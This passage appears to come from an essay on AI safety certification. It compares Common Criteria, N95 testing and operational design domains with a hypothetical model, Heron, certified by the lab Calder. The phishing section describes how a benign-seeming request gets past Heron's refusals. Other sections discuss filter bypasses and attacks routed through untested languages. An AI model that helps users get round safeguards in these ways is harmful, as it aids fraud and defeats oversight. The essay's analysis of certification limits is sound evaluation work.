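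Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003) reported that Microsoft had "heavily touted" its certificate. The company's announcement mentioned real-world scenarios but not the assumption about a friendly, well-managed network. Microsoft published the assumptions in a chapter of an administrator's guide called *Administering Windows 2000 Security*. Specialists could find them there, but a manager who had read only the announcement would have had little reason to look.

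A prominent "not assessed" line on the certificate would help professional buyers but do little for people who see only an advertisement. Hardly anyone reads the instructions for an N95 either. A better rule would require anyone who mentions the certificate, including in advertising, to mention its most important exclusion too. Microsoft could have written: "Certified for networks under a single management. Not assessed against determined attackers." Shapiro recommended writing "CAPP/EAL4", with the profile's initials before the level, which is accurate but which only a specialist would understand.

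A certifier also has to stop vendors from claiming certification they don't have. Murdoch and colleagues found that they could intercept PINs from a card payment terminal by cutting a small hole in its case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire that carried them. The maker advertised the terminal as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A laboratory had evaluated it, but no government body had certified it. The British banking industry's own scheme called such terminals "evaluated", which some vendors changed to "certified". According to Anderson, GCHQ, the British agency in charge, didn't consider this its problem because nobody had registered the evaluation with it.

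A certifier that registers its mark and acts against misuse, as NIOSH does with "N95", can largely control what companies claim, but it can't stop a newspaper from calling a model "certified safe".

### Exclusions as hints for attackers

Attackers can also learn where to look from published exclusions, so the two requests that got past Heron's filter belong in a confidential annex. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose giving an audit's full report to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, and publishing a redacted version.

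The annex creates a problem in court. Murdoch and colleagues describe disputes in which customers said that someone else had used their bank card. Banks asked courts to accept certification as evidence that the customer must have been careless or dishonest, but often withheld the certification reports, so the customers' experts couldn't identify the limits of the tests. If someone sued Larkfield after an attack and the company cited its certificate, the plaintiff's experts would need to see the annex under a confidentiality order. With that exception, the annex seems a good answer to the objection about attackers.

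### A limit that the product can enforce

Developers of self-driving vehicles define an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive itself. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, give road layout, speed limits and weather as examples. They contrast this approach with safety work on the most capable AI models, which typically addresses questions beyond any specific application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make bombs.

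Suppose a driverless shuttle's domain is a set of mapped city streets at up to 30 miles an hour, without snow. The passengers don't have to know these limits, because the shuttle can check its position and speed, and it can pull over when its sensors detect snow. Building the limits of the safety claim into the product is far more reliable than printing them on a label. It also improves on a Common Criteria certificate, whose assumptions the buyer has to enforce alone.

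The pharmacy could limit its tablet counter in this way by having the software accept photographs only from the pharmacy's own camera, and only if the light is good and no tablets overlap. Larkfield could also enforce some of the limits on Heron's certificate. For example, it could have Heron decline advanced biology questions in languages that Calder hasn't tested, though this would be unfair to biologists who write in Polish.

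Limits on who can use a system are much harder to enforce. A trained biologist can claim to be a student, and anyone planning an attack has a reason to look like an ordinary customer. A limit on driving in snow doesn't face this kind of deception. An operational design domain is therefore a good model for certificates about accidents, and for technical limits such as languages and tools, but it can't keep a skilled attacker out.

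### When a result extends to other threats

To certify Heron against a whole class of threats, Calder would need an argument as good as the one for N95s. That argument depends on three conditions:

- *A known mechanism.* The certifier can explain why the safeguard stops the tested threat, and the explanation also applies to the untested ones.
- *An ordering by difficulty.* The tested threat is at least as hard to stop as the others in the class, and a usable product can still pass the test.
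- *Checks outside the test.* Someone has tried other cases, preferably those most likely to break the argument, and the results fit.

For the N95, these are the physics of fibers, the particle size that filters catch least well, and the experiments with live bacteria. Organic vapors fail the second condition. The checks matter even when the theory is good. NIOSH had put the worst case at slightly the wrong size, and it took tests with very small particles to reveal the error.

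Some threats to AI systems can be ordered too. A group with 200 hours and inside knowledge can do anything it could do in 100 hours without that knowledge. Calder's result for its 20 teams therefore applies to similar groups that are less persistent or less informed. Skill is harder to order, because a biologist knows more than a student but might never think to ask a beginner's question that happens to get past the filter.

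Here is how the conditions apply to three claims.

*The pharmacy's system catches at least 99 percent of wrong counts, whatever caused them.* Suppose the tablets weigh 100 milligrams on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and a tray holds at most 100. The system weighs the tray and gives a warning if the result differs from the weight implied by the model's count by more than 50 milligrams, or half a tablet. This simple check works the same way whether the model miscounted because of a shadow or because tablets overlapped.

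Errors can also be ranked by how hard they are to catch. The hardest is one missing tablet on the fullest tray, because small differences in weight between tablets add up. For 100 tablets, the standard deviation of the total is 2 × √100, or 20 milligrams. The warning threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from the expected weight of a tray one tablet short, so the scale misses about 0.6 percent of such errors. With 30 tablets it misses about three in a million. Testing the scale on nearly full trays that are one tablet short therefore also covers larger errors and emptier trays.

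A check with a new batch of tablets would expose a weakness. If the batch is 1 percent heavier than usual, 99 tablets weigh almost exactly as much as 100 normal ones, and the missing tablet goes unnoticed. The claim passes if the certificate requires the pharmacy to calibrate the scale carefully for each batch. The claim doesn't cover cases where the count is correct but the tablets are the wrong kind. It passes only because the safeguard is outside the model, so nobody has to predict how the model will fail.

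*Heron refused 999 of 1,000 requests for phishing emails, so criminals can't use it for phishing.* Heron refuses when a request shows signs of fraud. But as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, a phishing email is just a regular email. It might mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click on a link. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which isn't shown to the model. If a criminal asks for a reminder to a colleague, the request contains no signs of fraud that would trigger a refusal.

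The order of difficulty is fairly clear, but the 1,000 requests are at the easy end. To pass at the hard end, Heron would have to refuse to write ordinary work emails, and nobody would buy it. Narayanan and Kapoor found in small trials that language models can write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person, which also counts against Larkfield's claim. Larkfield can truthfully claim only that Heron refuses most requests that openly mention phishing, which is worth very little. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on defenses elsewhere, such as email scanners and lists of malicious links.

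*Heron's safeguards work in English, Spanish and Mandarin, so they work in every language.* This claim fails less badly. If Heron's refusals depend on the meaning of a request and not on particular words, the same mechanism may well work in Polish, but Calder has no evidence that the refusals depend on meaning. Languages also have no obvious order of difficulty, because Heron may refuse less reliably in a rare language but may also give worse coaching there.

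Calder could test ten more languages, chosen at random. If the safeguards worked in all ten, it could say with 95 percent confidence only that they fail in fewer than about 26 percent of languages, since 0.74 to the power of 10 is about 0.05. That might reassure a hospital that uses an untested language, but an attacker needs only a translation program and one language in which the safeguards fail.

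In this case Calder doesn't need to extend the result. If Heron supports 100 languages, testing each one with 600 requests would take 60,000 requests. A computer can send those in a few weeks, and most of the cost would be finding people who can judge the answers.
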